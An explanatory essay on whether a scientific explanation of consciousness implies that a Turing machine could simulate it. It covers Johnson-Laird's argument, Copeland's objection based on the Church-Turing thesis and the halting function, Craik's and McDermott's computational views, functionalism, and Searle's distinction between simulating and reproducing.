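# Does a scientific explanation of consciousness imply that a computer could simulate it?

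## The argument and the ideas it uses

In 1987 the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird published the chapter "How Could Consciousness Arise from the Computations of the Brain?" in the collection *Mindwaves*. He argued that anyone who thinks science can explain consciousness must accept either that consciousness is itself a computational process or that a computer program can model it, as programs model the weather. The philosopher Jack Copeland replied that this does not follow, because science might explain something, even a machine, that no ordinary computer could simulate.

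Consciousness here means subjective experience. The philosopher Thomas Nagel summed up the problem in 1974 with the question "What is it like to be something?" In Daniel Dennett's examples, bricks and hamburgers have no experience at all, people plainly do, and bats, dogs and dolphins seem to. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block uses the term P-consciousness, which covers the experiential side of sensations, feelings and perceptions. For instance, hearing a sound from the left feels different from hearing it from the right.

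People also use the word in other ways. Chalmers (1995) lists several: a mental state is conscious if the person can report it, an action if it is deliberate, and an organism if it is awake. He sees no real issue about whether science can explain these things, since a neural or computational mechanism would explain them. Johnson-Laird's conclusion would surprise few people if it were about consciousness in one of these senses, but it is a large claim about experience.

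### The text and its three steps

The argument is a short passage on page 252 of *Mindwaves*. The wording here comes from Copeland's quotation of it in the 2002 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Copeland left out several parts of the passage and supplied the words "consciousness", "Church-Turing" and "functionalism" in square brackets.

The argument starts from two assumptions, that consciousness is "scientifically explicable" and that the Church-Turing thesis is correct. Its conclusion depends on whether one accepts functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role (what causes it and what it causes), whatever it is made of. Someone who rejects functionalism should hold that a program could model consciousness "in the same way that, say, the weather can be modelled". Someone who accepts it "should believe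 that consciousness is a computational process".

Set out in full, the reasoning has three steps, though the quoted words leave some of them unspoken:

1. Whatever science can explain has a mathematical description.
2. A Turing machine, which is an idealised digital computer, can simulate whatever has a mathematical description.
3. If functionalism is true, then simulating consciousness also produces it.

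Write E for "science can explain consciousness", M for "consciousness has a mathematical description", S for "a Turing machine can simulate consciousness", F for functionalism and C for "consciousness is a computational process". The argument is then:

- E → M
- M → S
- (S and F) → C
- Therefore, if E, then S; and if F as well, then C.

The argument is valid. Given E, the first two premises imply S, and if functionalism is also true, the third implies C. Without functionalism, S still holds, as in the comparison with the weather. Functionalism therefore bears only on whether the simulation would be conscious, not on whether a computer could run it. The claim that a computation produces consciousness is weaker than the claim that consciousness is a computation, but functionalists connect the two by holding that anything with the right causal organisation has the mental state itself. The argument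 also implies that anyone who denies that a Turing machine could simulate consciousness must either reject a premise or conclude that science cannot explain consciousness.

The argument needs its second step, that a Turing machine can simulate any process that has a mathematical description. Copeland called this claim Thesis S in 2002 and now calls it the simulation thesis. His 2002 wording also covers any process that is "scientifically describable or scientifically explicable", which combines the argument's first two steps. Johnson-Laird's conclusion follows if "the thesis" is the simulation thesis, but the thesis that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward in 1936 had a different subject.

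### What a clerk can calculate

Before electronic machines existed, a "computer" was a person. Many thousands of people in business, government and research did calculations by rote, and theirs was the work that Turing had in mind. In the 2023 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Copeland defines the methods they followed. A method for getting some result is *effective* when

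- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions, each written in finitely many symbols;
- it yields the result in a finite number of steps, if nobody makes a mistake;
- a human being can carry it out, in practice or in principle, with nothing but paper and pencil;
- it demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity of that person.

Long multiplication is an effective method. So is the truth-table test in logic, which a clerk can use to decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true no matter which of its parts are true. The table becomes unmanageable for a formula with more than a few parts, but the method still counts as effective because the definition allows the clerk unlimited time and paper.

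The definition is informal because it does not specify what counts as insight. Turing needed an exact one for his work on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which was to find an effective method of telling whether any given formula of a basic system of logic is provable. He wanted to show that there is no such method, so he had to account for every possible method.

His answer was the Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans the tape, and a finite number of internal states. Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, counts six basic operations: the machine can move the tape one square to the left, move it one square to the right, read the symbol under the head, replace that symbol, change its state, and halt. The current state and the scanned symbol determine what the machine does next. A function is *Turing-computable* if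 some Turing machine can work out its values. The universal Turing machine can carry out the steps of any other Turing machine when its tape contains a description of that machine.

Turing modelled his machine on a clerk calculating by rote, and listed what he took to be the essential features of that work. The clerk can recognise only finitely many kinds of symbol, see a limited number of squares at a glance, and shift attention a limited distance at a time. Each elementary operation changes at most one symbol. The clerk has a finite number of relevant states of mind, and the current one, together with the symbols in view, determines the next move. Turing argued that his kind of machine can reproduce each of these features. A one-dimensional tape replaces the clerk's two-dimensional sheet, and a state of the machine replaces each state of mind.

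If the list is right, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a clerk, or anyone else, can calculate by an effective method. The claim that it can is the Church-Turing thesis. Church reached his version independently, by a different route. He proposed to identify the effectively calculable functions of positive integers with the recursive functions, which turned out to be exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. Later attempts to define effective calculability precisely produced the same class, and logicians generally take this agreement as strong evidence for the thesis.

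Few people doubt the thesis, although no proof of it is generally accepted. Turing thought that all arguments for it were ultimately "appeals to intuition". Kurt Gödel admired Turing's analysis but complained that Turing had ignored the fact that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing", so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit.

For Johnson-Laird's argument, the strength of the evidence for the Church-Turing thesis matters less than what the thesis claims. The thesis is about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper by following rules. It does not cover hurricanes, brains, or machines in general. Copeland points out in *The Broad Conception of Computation* that neither Turing nor Church ever claimed that Turing machines can compute whatever any machine can.

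### A function that no Turing machine computes

The difference matters because some well-defined functions are not Turing-computable, so a mathematical description of a process does not guarantee that a Turing machine can compute it. Every Turing-machine program is a finite list of instructions, so one can number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, so there are real numbers whose digits no Turing machine can generate. For each such number, no Turing machine computes the function that takes 1 to its first digit, 2 to its second, and so on.

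The best-known single example is the halting function. Some Turing machines finish their work and stop, while others run on for ever. Number the machines, and define:

- H(x, y) = 1 if machine number x eventually halts when it starts with the number y on its tape;
- H(x, y) = 0 if it never halts.

H is precisely defined and gives exactly one value for every pair of numbers, but no Turing machine computes it.

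Suppose that some Turing machine, A, computed H. Then one could build another machine, D, that contains A. Given a number n, D copies n and runs A on the pair (n, n), which yields H(n, n). D loops forever if the result is 1 and halts if it is 0. A Turing machine can copy, loop and halt, so D is also a Turing machine and has its own number in the list. Call that number d, and suppose D starts with d on its tape.

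- If D halts, then H(d, d) = 1. But D loops for ever when the result is 1, so it does not halt.
- If D does not halt, then H(d, d) = 0. But D halts when the result is 0, so it halts.

Both cases end in contradiction, so there is no such machine as A.

Half of the task is easy. To find the cases where H is 1, let the universal machine work through the steps of machine x on input y; if x halts, that will come out sooner or later. The difficulty is with the machines that never halt, because no finite stretch of running is always enough to show that a machine will not stop at some later point. By the Church-Turing thesis a clerk can do no better. (Writers usually credit the halting problem to Turing, as Copeland once did. In the 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he credits it to the logician Martin Davis, in the early 1950s.)

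The halting function H therefore has a complete, two-line mathematical description, but no Turing machine can compute it. If the successive states of some physical process followed the values of H, that process would also have a mathematical description, but no Turing machine could simulate it. This would not contradict the Church-Turing thesis of 1936, since no clerk could calculate those values either. The thesis has no bearing on whether nature contains any such process.

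In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland explains what the second step would need. A Turing machine can simulate an organ exactly if effectively calculable functions are enough to describe the organ's inner workings completely and the input to the organ is also Turing-computable. It cannot do so if the description involves functions that are not effectively calculable. Copeland considers it an open question which kind of function a completed neuroscience will use. So if "the thesis" in Johnson-Laird's argument is the thesis of 1936, the argument lacks the premise that effectively calculable functions are enough to describe the brain. Copeland classes the inference from that thesis to a simulable brain as a fallacy.

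Johnson-Laird may have had grounds for taking the missing premise for granted. In *A Model Science*, in the London Review of Books, the psychologist George Miller describes Johnson-Laird's earlier demand that psychologists state theories of cognition as "effective procedures", from which someone might construct a program. If every scientific explanation must meet this condition, it follows almost immediately that a computer could simulate whatever science explains. A clerk could follow a theory in that form, and the actual Church-Turing thesis covers any procedure a clerk can follow. But the argument's first step then becomes the much stronger claim that science explains only what it can turn into an effective procedure. That claim is far from obvious, and it goes well beyond the observation that scientists use mathematics.

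Others state the premise about simulation explicitly. The blog Conscious Entities (2014) gives what the blogger admits is a crude summary of an argument by a writer named O'Brien: the world consists of physical processes, any physical process can run on a computer, so it must be possible to run consciousness on a computer. This version doesn't rely on Church, Turing or scientific explanation, but it has its own weakness, because "run on a computer" can mean several things.

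### Predicting, simulating, explaining and reproducing

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle separates three questions: whether the brain is a digital computer, whether the mind is a program, and whether a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain. A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another. Searle argues that the mind is not a program, because programs are purely formal and minds have contents, but he does not object to the idea that a computer could simulate the brain. When considering Johnson-Laird's argument, it helps to distinguish between predicting a system, simulating it, explaining it as a computer, and reproducing it.

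Predicting a system means answering some question about what it will do, while simulating it means computing descriptions of its successive states to a stated accuracy. Copeland calls a simulation perfect if the machine can give these descriptions to any number of decimal places, at moments as close together as anyone likes. The definition of simulation includes a stated accuracy because a quantity such as temperature may take any real number as its value, and a Turing machine can generate the digits of only some real numbers.

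The halting function shows that simulation does not guarantee prediction. The universal machine can simulate every Turing machine step by step, yet no Turing machine can determine in all cases whether a given one will halt. Copeland writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a Turing machine might likewise be able to simulate a physical system even though certain questions about the system have no computable answer. Prediction also does not require simulation. Anyone can predict that a cup of tea will cool to room temperature without computing the path of a single molecule. So if neuroscientists could never predict what a person will feel next year, that would not show that the brain cannot be simulated. Nor would always being able to predict when a person will report pain mean that they had simulated the brain.

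Explaining a system as a computer is different from simulating it on one. It means claiming that the system does what it does *by* computing. The stock examples of simulation, which Copeland collects from the literature, are hurricanes, the motion of the planets and the digestion of pizza. A program can compute where Mars will be, but astronomers don't explain the orbit by supposing that Mars computes it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, defines computationalism as the view that inner computations explain mental capacities. He treats it as an empirical hypothesis and argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not support it. Even a perfect simulation of the brain would leave the hypothesis open.

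Reproducing a system means making another real instance of it. Simulating a rainstorm doesn't do this, because nobody gets wet. But simulating some abstract things does reproduce them. In an example from Conscious Entities, a program that simulates a flight to Paris takes nobody there, but the route it works out is the actual route, not just a simulated one. The third step of Johnson-Laird's argument requires consciousness to be like the route, whereas the comparison with the weather treats it as like the rain.

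A further complication is that a program does nothing until a physical system runs it. The relation between the program and that system is called *implementation*. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, David Chalmers says that a system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Functionalism is also about causal roles, so on a functionalist view a machine needs the right causal organisation, as well as the right output, to produce consciousness. A machine might compute correct descriptions of a brain's states while its own causes and effects were organised quite differently from the brain's. A functionalist could then accept that it simulated the brain but deny that it was conscious.

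### The positions

Copeland reports that Johnson-Laird's two outcomes are part of a longer list (p. 252), which has three mutually exclusive positions on the mind and computation and one remaining alternative, that consciousness cannot be explained scientifically. One of the three positions is that a full account of cognition will need procedures that no computer can carry out, so Johnson-Laird had not overlooked this possibility. His argument excludes it only for those who accept the thesis. Copeland objects that someone can accept everything Church and Turing claimed in 1936 and still hold this position.

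The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose classified the views in much the same way in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), labelling them A to D. His list is about conscious awareness, whereas Copeland states his three positions in terms of the brain and cognition, so the two lists match only roughly. Someone could well hold one view about reasoning and another about experience.

Copeland adds two hypotheses, both of which use the *oracle machine* that Turing described in his 1938 doctoral thesis. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra basic operation that gives the values of a function no Turing machine can compute, such as H. Copeland counts oracle machines as computing machines, so he distinguishes his hypotheses from the view that no computing machine can simulate the brain. Penrose's C rules out only simulation by ordinary computation, so both hypotheses would fall under C, although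 Penrose believes that his own argument also counts against simulation by oracle machines.

Johnson-Laird has his own computational theory of consciousness. Dennett also favors a computational account. In *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he writes that the possibility of a conscious computer strikes some scientists and philosophers as "a beautiful idea".

| View | Place in Johnson-Laird's list | Penrose's letter | Who holds or proposes it |
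|---|---|---|---|
| The brain or mind is a computer equivalent to some Turing machine, and consciousness comes from its computations | One of the three positions | A | Johnson-Laird, Dennett |
| A Turing machine can simulate the brain, but the brain is not a computer (B adds that simulation alone would not produce awareness) | One of the three positions | B | Searle |
| No computing machine can simulate everything the brain does | One of the three positions | C | Penrose |
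| The brain is an oracle machine | Absent; Copeland adds it | Would come under C | Copeland, as an open hypothesis |
| An oracle machine can simulate the brain and no Turing machine can, but the brain is not itself an oracle machine | Absent; Copeland adds it | Would come under C | Copeland, as an open hypothesis |
| Science cannot explain consciousness | The remaining alternative | D | Johnson-Laird's opening assumption sets it aside |

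## The view that consciousness is a computation

Johnson-Laird holds that consciousness is a computational process. He names the functionalism in his argument after the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that people think by running small models of the world in their heads. Johnson-Laird added a theory of which model, in which part of the system, makes a creature conscious.

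### Craik's working models

An engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train without first building the bridge and sending a train over it. Craik divides this kind of thinking into three stages:

1. The engineer translates external things into symbols, such as words or numbers.
2. By reasoning, the engineer gets from these symbols to others.
3. The engineer translates the new symbols back, either by building the bridge to the design or by seeing that events match the prediction.

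Machines can go through the same stages. One of Craik's examples is Lord Kelvin's tide predictor. The height of the tide at a port is roughly a sum of regular oscillations, which come from the movements of the Moon, the Sun and the Earth:

h(t) = A₀ + A₁cos(ω₁t + φ₁) + A₂cos(ω₂t + φ₂) + … + Aₙcos(ωₙt + φₙ)

Here A₀ is the average level, and each later term has a size A, a speed ω and a starting point φ. Kelvin's machine has a pulley for each oscillation. The pulleys rise and fall at different rates, and a cord running over all of them adds their movements. The operator sets the pulleys from past records of the tide, turns the handle, and reads the predicted height of the water at a future hour.

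Craik counts the machine as a model of the tide, although it looks nothing like the sea, because it has "a similar relation-structure" to the tide, meaning that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time. He hypothesizes that brains also model the world this way. The senses translate outside events into patterns of neural activity, those patterns interact and excite others, and the resulting patterns drive the muscles. An animal with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its own possible actions can try out several actions in the model and perform only the best one.

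Craik says little about consciousness in his chapter. He writes that if the hypothesis is right, matter is conscious when it has certain kinds of physical organisation, though he calls this a remote speculation. His view is still recognisably functionalist. Pulleys, neurons and electronic parts can all model the tide, so the material makes no difference as long as the parts affect one another in the right way. Johnson-Laird applies the same principle to consciousness.

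But Craik's view does not imply that a Turing machine could do what the brain does. His examples include Kelvin's pulleys and the differential analyser, which solved equations with turning shafts and wheels. Both move continuously, whereas a Turing machine works in separate steps with a finite stock of symbols. Craik does think machines that count are more flexible. A machine that represented squares and cubes by pointers moving along three axes would stop when the cube grew as large as the machine, while one that counted gear teeth could go on to any power if it had enough dials. But he doesn't require a model to be a counting machine.

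A Turing machine can do the tide predictor's job. It can compute each cosine to any stated accuracy, and for any fixed period it can use fractions close enough to the true values of A, ω and φ. This is true of sums of cosines, but not of everything that Craik would call a model. If some process in nature followed the values of the halting function H, a second process of the same kind would be a model of it in Craik's sense, though no Turing machine could simulate either. So a brain could work as Craik supposed even if no Turing machine could simulate it.

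Colombo and Piccinini, in *The Computational Theory of Mind* (2023), credit the link between minds and Turing machines to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts, who published their theory in the same year as Craik's book. A typical neuron either sends a full signal or sends none, so McCulloch and Pitts wrote 1 for a signal and 0 for its absence. With some simplifications, they showed that small circuits of neurons carry out the logical operations AND, OR and NOT. They conjectured that such circuits could form the control unit of a Turing machine, and the logician Stephen Kleene proved this in 1956.

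Johnson-Laird brings Turing machines into his theory of consciousness because he demands that psychologists state their theories as effective procedures, not because of anything in Craik.

### Johnson-Laird's operating system

Johnson-Laird set out a theory of consciousness in *Mental models* (1983) and returned to it in the 1987 chapter and again in 1988. He gives Craik's small-scale models a large part in mental life. People build them when they perceive something or understand what someone tells them, and they reason by manipulating them. As Scaruffi puts it in *Philip Johnson-Laird* (2000), a sentence is a procedure for building, changing or extending a model. The theory of consciousness is about how a brain might organise this work.

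The theory starts with many specialised processors that run in parallel and send messages to each other. While a person walks down a street talking to a friend, separate processors keep her balance, analyse the sounds of speech and find the next word. This part of the theory is meant to explain why people are unaware of most of what their brains do.

Independent processors can interfere with each other. For example, two of them might deadlock, each waiting for a message from the other before doing anything. Johnson-Laird therefore arranges the processors in a hierarchy, so that a higher one can interrupt those below it and decide which goes first. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) propose that emotions have a related function, co-ordinating processes in the nervous system that otherwise run more or less independently.

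Johnson-Laird calls the top level of the hierarchy the operating system, after the program that starts, stops and schedules the other programs on a computer. The processors below it work in parallel, but the operating system works one step at a time, and Johnson-Laird identifies it with the conscious mind. This would explain why people can walk and talk at once but can't consciously work through two sums at once.

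The operating system receives the results of the lower processors but cannot inspect how they arrived at them. Johnson-Laird uses this to explain the limits of awareness, such as why a person can recognise a face without knowing how. The degree of control can also vary. In *A propos de Johnson Laird, L'ordinateur et l'esprit*, a review of his 1988 book *The Computer and the Mind*, Meunier and Berten report that he contrasts daydreaming, which is fast and involuntary, with mental arithmetic, which is deliberate and conscious.

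Finally, the operating system has a model of itself, including what it can do and what it is doing now. Johnson-Laird holds that this model must be incomplete, because a complete one would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. He also holds that the model gives only partial control over the unconscious processes. (A program can hold a full copy of its own instructions without this regress, but it cannot hold a full record of its current state in a finite memory with room left for anything else, because the record is part of that state.) The self-model is meant to explain self-awareness and intention, and its gaps are meant to explain why people cannot stop blushing at will.

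To see the parts working together, suppose that a woman is deciding whether to take a job in another city.

1. Lower processors turn the marks on the offer letter into meaning, bring back a memory of a friend who moved there, and speed up her heart. The operating system receives the offer, the memory and a feeling of unease.
2. It builds one model in which she takes the job and another in which she stays, and compares how they turn out. At this stage she is deciding, but she need not be aware that she is.
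3. It builds a further model that represents the operating system itself, comparing the same two outcomes for the third time that evening. Now she is aware of deciding.
4. It can then compare ways of deciding, just as it compared the jobs. She might write a list, ring her sister or toss a coin.

Johnson-Laird connects free will with this last ability, choosing how to choose. The example also shows the limits of the self-model. The woman knows that she is uneasy but cannot access the process that produced the unease, so any explanation she gives herself is a guess and may be wrong. She also uses only one or two levels of self-description, so the regress never starts.

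As a theory of control, Johnson-Laird's account covers the limits of awareness, the fact that conscious thought deals with one thing at a time, and the difference between doing something and knowing that one is doing it. Its weak point is the unease in step 1. The theory requires a signal to reach the operating system and affect the comparison. This explains what the signal does, but it is much less clear why the signal should feel like anything.

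One group of researchers has tried to build a system of roughly this kind. *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* splits Craik's small-scale model into a model of the world and a model of the agent. The CRONOS project gave both to a robot whose body works much like a human one. The paper claims only that such a model of the agent might be a useful analogue of a conscious entity.

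### McDermott's robot

The computer scientist Drew McDermott also bases consciousness on a self-model, but he focuses more on what the model would contain. In 1992 he said the key idea is that the system "has a model of itself as conscious", a remark Marvin Minsky quotes in *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*. In *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), McDermott develops this idea by asking what an intelligent robot would have to believe about itself. By "believe" he means only that the robot's model represents things that way.

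McDermott starts with free will. He imagines a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot has a model of the scene in which the symbol R stands for the robot itself. The model predicts that R will be destroyed if R stays put. But whether R stays put depends on what the robot does once it has the prediction, so the model cannot work out R's next move in advance. If the robot tried to predict itself by running a faster simulation of R, it would reach the point where R starts a faster simulation, and it would get no further. The model can predict only that R will survive if it rolls away and not otherwise, so the robot rolls away. A robot that chooses actions this way has to treat its own choices as open, even though every step has a cause, and McDermott thinks that this is all there is to free will.

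McDermott then applies the method to perception. Suppose the robot sees a straight stick appear to bend as it enters water, then feels the stick and finds it straight. A simple robot would only correct its first report. To report that the stick *appeared* bent, the robot needs what he calls introspective access to its visual system, which means using the system's output as information about that system as well as about the world. Archer fish, which shoot down insects with drops of water, look through the surface all the time, and evolution has probably built the correction into their vision. If so, they never have access to the distorted appearance. People have access to perceptual outputs they don't believe, because a wrong reading can help them work out what is really there.

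In McDermott's main example, which is about colour, the robot has three colour filters like those of the human eye and can judge which colours are alike about as well as a person can. It has access to these judgments but to no information about the filters or the calculations behind them. The robot then picks out a green house in a picture, and someone asks how it knows that the house is green. It can reply that the house looks like other green things. If the questioner asks what they have in common, it can report only that they share some quality it can't analyse further, because the judgments of likeness are the only thing that connects its colour system to its speech.

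Philosophers use the word *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of green, and they often say that these are simple, directly present and impossible to describe. According to McDermott, the robot would describe its colours in the same terms because introspection has to stop somewhere. A differently designed robot might have access to its colours as strings of binary digits, but then it couldn't say how it tells a 1 from a 0. A robot's reasons for its values also end somewhere. It might avoid a burning building because of the heat, but it would have no further reason for disliking heat. McDermott concludes that a robot's sensation of extreme heat would have a quality it couldn't analyse and a badness it couldn't question, which is close to how people describe pain.

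So far, McDermott has argued that an intelligent robot would have something *like* experience. He then claims that human consciousness is exactly this. He compares the self to a computer file. A file's data are blocks of bits scattered across a disk, and another block describes how they fit together. Without that description, the bits would not be a file. In the same way, he thinks, the robot's self exists partly because the robot has a model that contains a self and acts according to that model.

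The computer scientists Lenore, Manuel and Avrim Blum have proposed a similar model, the Conscious Turing Machine. According to Closer To Truth's *Blums' Conscious Turing Machine*, awareness arises in the machine when all of its processors receive the same broadcast information, and it too has internal models of the world. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, takes as a working hypothesis that carrying out the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They call this computational functionalism. They use it to turn neuroscientific theories of consciousness into lists of features to look for in AI systems, a method they developed further in 2025. They don't claim to have established the hypothesis, so their use of it is not evidence for it.

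### Functionalism without computation

Computational functionalism combines two ideas that don't have to go together, and Piccinini (2004) separates them in *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*. Functionalism is the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, and computationalism is the view that those roles are computational. Piccinini assumes in this paper that neither view entails the other and argues for it elsewhere, but his history of the two ideas includes good examples of how they can be separated.

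The philosopher Jerry Fodor explained functional analysis with a car engine. A valve lifter is whatever opens the valves that let fuel into the cylinders. In some engines a camshaft does this, and in others a different part could. Something is therefore a valve lifter because of its causal role, not its material. This is functionalism about valve lifters, even though a valve lifter doesn't compute anything.

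The other example is the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who introduced functionalism by comparing mental states with the internal states of a Turing machine. In the paper that first set out the doctrine, which he presented in 1962 and published in 1967, he also wrote that it was "somewhat unlikely that either the mind or the brain is a Turing Machine". He thought mental states probably follow one another by laws of chance, with time delays that matter. He still claimed that a Turing machine could simulate such a system as closely as anyone liked, although Piccinini points out that he gave neither an argument nor a reference for this.

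A person can also accept computationalism without accepting functionalism. They might agree that neurons compute, and that these computations explain how people remember and speak, but think that a state is painful because of the neurons' chemistry. They would then expect a computer running the same program to behave as if it were in pain but feel nothing.

Piccinini's distinction exposes a gap in the third step of Johnson-Laird's argument, which infers from functionalism and the possibility of simulation that consciousness is a computation. The same reasoning fails for engines. A Turing machine can simulate an engine to any desired accuracy, and functionalism is true of valve lifters, but the simulation contains no valve lifters because nothing in it lifts a valve. The step needs a further premise, that a computation can fill the causal roles that make up consciousness.

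Craik gives some reason to believe this. He notes that a nervous system, unlike a bridge builder, never has to produce a new physical object. Its "answer" to a problem is a pattern of activity, and a machine made of a different material can have a pattern of the same form. If experience depends only on such patterns, it is more like working out a route than lifting a valve. But that is a substantial claim, and functionalism alone doesn't imply it. Even someone who grants that the patterns are computational in a broad sense may deny that they are Turing-computable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* disputes the common assumption that a computational theory must be a theory of Turing machines, because some theorists think that physical processes could compute more than Turing machines can.

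### Why believe it?

Colombo and Piccinini support the computational theory of mind mainly by citing its contribution to the mind-body problem, its ability to explain mental phenomena, and the success of computational models and artificial intelligence. These are good reasons to think that perception, memory and reasoning involve computation, but they apply only partly to experience. Colombo and Piccinini themselves list consciousness among the things the theory has yet to accommodate.

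McDermott's argument about experience starts with very simple nervous systems, such as a leech's, which biologists can map and whose activity they can model as computation. Nobody sees any place for experience in such a model. But as far as anyone understands the human brain, he says, the events in it don't seem different in kind from those in a leech's nervous system. So experience comes either from more computation of the same general sort or from some brain structure that nobody has identified. McDermott predicts that scientists will eventually have to explain consciousness without any such structure.

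He also claims that some old puzzles disappear once one thinks of the brain as a computer. One is how a pain can be in the toe if the experience is a state of neurons in the head. He answers that the signal specifies where the pain is, and the person feels it there. This is why nerve damage can cause pain in a distant part of the body.

What people say about their own experience strengthens the case. Suppose neuroscientists could give a complete computational explanation of why a person says "this hurts", and of why philosophers write books about the feel of pain. If experience were something extra and non-computational, it would have played no part in producing those words. People would have said the same things without it, so their words would be no evidence that it exists. Chalmers makes a related point with a thought experiment in which electronic parts gradually replace a person's neurons.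 An opponent can deny that a computational explanation of what people say will ever be complete, as Penrose does, or accept that experience has no effect on what people say about it. Most people would probably not accept the second option, so the argument depends on the prediction that neuroscientists will find such an explanation.

Johnson-Laird suggests in *The Computer and the Mind* that the mind may stand to the brain as a program stands to a computer. Ian Hacking rejects this comparison in his review, *Making up the mind*, arguing that minds are not things at all. In his view, English speakers use the noun "mind" to talk about a mixed collection of abilities and acts, so hardly anything true of a computer is either true or false of a mind. This counts against careless uses of the word, but a computationalist can do without the word and claim that a brain has certain abilities and experiences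 because it carries out certain computations. Hacking allows that one can compare a brain with a laptop.

### Access, report and experience

A more serious objection is that theories like these explain how information becomes available for use and report, but leave out experience. Block distinguishes P-consciousness from *access consciousness*, which a state has when its information is available for reasoning, speech and action. The operating system has this kind of access to results from lower processors, and the robot has it to its judgments of colour. *Doing and Feeling*, a post on the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's blog, makes the objection using the example of a thermostat. It argues that machines that monitor their own internal states are common and easy to build, and that adding fluent language only makes their reports more impressive. The post reserves the word "conscious" for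 systems that feel those states.

The thermostat is a fair objection to the claim that self-monitoring is enough for consciousness, but neither Johnson-Laird nor McDermott makes that claim. Dennett, who is on their side, points out that part of a system can have access to information without the person having it. For example, some levels of the visual system must use information about changes in the inner ear, but nobody is conscious of that information. Johnson-Laird's theory allows for this, since it says that only what reaches the operating system is conscious. An objector can still ask why information should feel like something when it reaches the top of the hierarchy if it felt like nothing lower down.

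McDermott expects this question and admits that a computational explanation of experience will always sound like "explaining away". He thinks that almost any materialist explanation would, including the correct one, because people's intuitions about matter and mind are so different. His theory also predicts the intuition that experience is more than computation. A robot that examines its own experience can rely only on its self-model, in which colours have qualities that it can't analyse. The robot could know and accept the whole theory and still find that green seems to have something extra. So people can be expected to have this intuition whether or not it is true.

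This reply weakens the objection, because the intuition alone can't refute the theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is true. The robot would make the same reports whether or not it had experiences, so McDermott needs some other reason to say that its states are the same as human experiences. His reason is that nothing in the brain other than computation seems likely to account for consciousness. He concedes that he can describe the kind of evidence that would settle the question but cannot provide it.

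A computationalist could also defend a more limited claim. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) distinguishes finding out which physical systems have minds from making it intelligible that they do. The first task requires necessary and sufficient conditions, and someone might complete it and still be puzzled about how subjective states arise. Johnson-Laird's operating system could then be a correct answer to the first question even if it made no progress on what Chalmers calls the hard problem, why any of this processing comes with experience. But if the theory offers only conditions, its defenders need evidence that those conditions are the right ones. Reports of experience can't provide it, because the critics' objection is that a system could produce the reports without the experience.

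## The view that consciousness can be modelled like the weather but not produced

Some critics of computational theories grant that a computer could simulate a conscious brain, but deny that anything in the computer would then be conscious. Penrose labelled this position B, and John Searle is its best-known defender. Someone who holds it can agree with Johnson-Laird that a program could model consciousness as programs model the weather, but rejects the third step of his argument, from simulating consciousness to producing it.

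### How a weather model works

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes. In a modern global model, a box might be ten kilometres across, with about a hundred boxes stacked above each patch of ground. For each box, the computer stores values such as air temperature, pressure, humidity, and wind speed and direction. Forecasters take the starting values from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites, and use an earlier forecast to fill in where there are no measurements.

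The program then works out how the numbers change. It applies Newton's laws of motion to the air, together with equations for the conservation of mass, energy and water. These equations describe continuous change, which the program approximates in short time steps. Suppose that a wind blows from the west at speed u. During a step of length Δt, a box of width Δx takes in some air from its western neighbour, and a simple formula for its new temperature is:

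new T = T − (u × Δt ÷ Δx) × (T − T of the western box)

Suppose the box is 10 kilometres wide and at 12°C, its neighbour is at 10°C, and the wind blows at 10 metres per second. In a five-minute step the air moves 3 kilometres, or 0.3 of a box, so the new temperature is 12 − 0.3 × 2 = 11.4°C. Real models use more accurate formulas and allow for sunshine, friction with the ground and much else, but they work in the same way. The program updates every box and starts again from the updated numbers. Twelve steps give the state of the atmosphere an hour later.

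Rain is another of these numbers. When a box contains more water vapour than air at its temperature can hold, the program moves the excess into a total for cloud water, and some of that into a total for rain. It might then predict 4 millimetres of rain in a certain box between three and four o'clock. Small errors in the starting measurements grow as the program runs, so forecasts get worse after several days, but even a perfect forecast would be a description of rain.

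People can carry out this procedure without a machine. The mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a six-hour forecast by hand and published it in 1922, though it was badly wrong. He also imagined a hall in which 64,000 human computers would calculate the world's weather as fast as it happened. Their calculations would not have produced any rain, even when they were modelling a heavy storm.

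### Searle's position

Searle thinks a computer can simulate the brain in the same sense that it can simulate the weather, the New York stock market or the pattern of flights over Latin America. He infers this from Church's thesis, though Copeland disputes the inference. But Searle insists that a simulation is not a duplicate, and that a simulation of the brain leaves out experience.

Searle's example is seeing a car approach. Light strikes the retina and sets off a series of electrochemical reactions, which end in a visual experience. Searle calls this experience "as specific and as concrete as a hurricane or the digestion of a meal". A computer model of vision takes in data about the light and eventually prints a sentence such as "There is a car coming toward me". A person who sees the car might say the same words. Searle thinks this is why people confuse the two cases, even though the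 model has produced only symbols and no visual experience.

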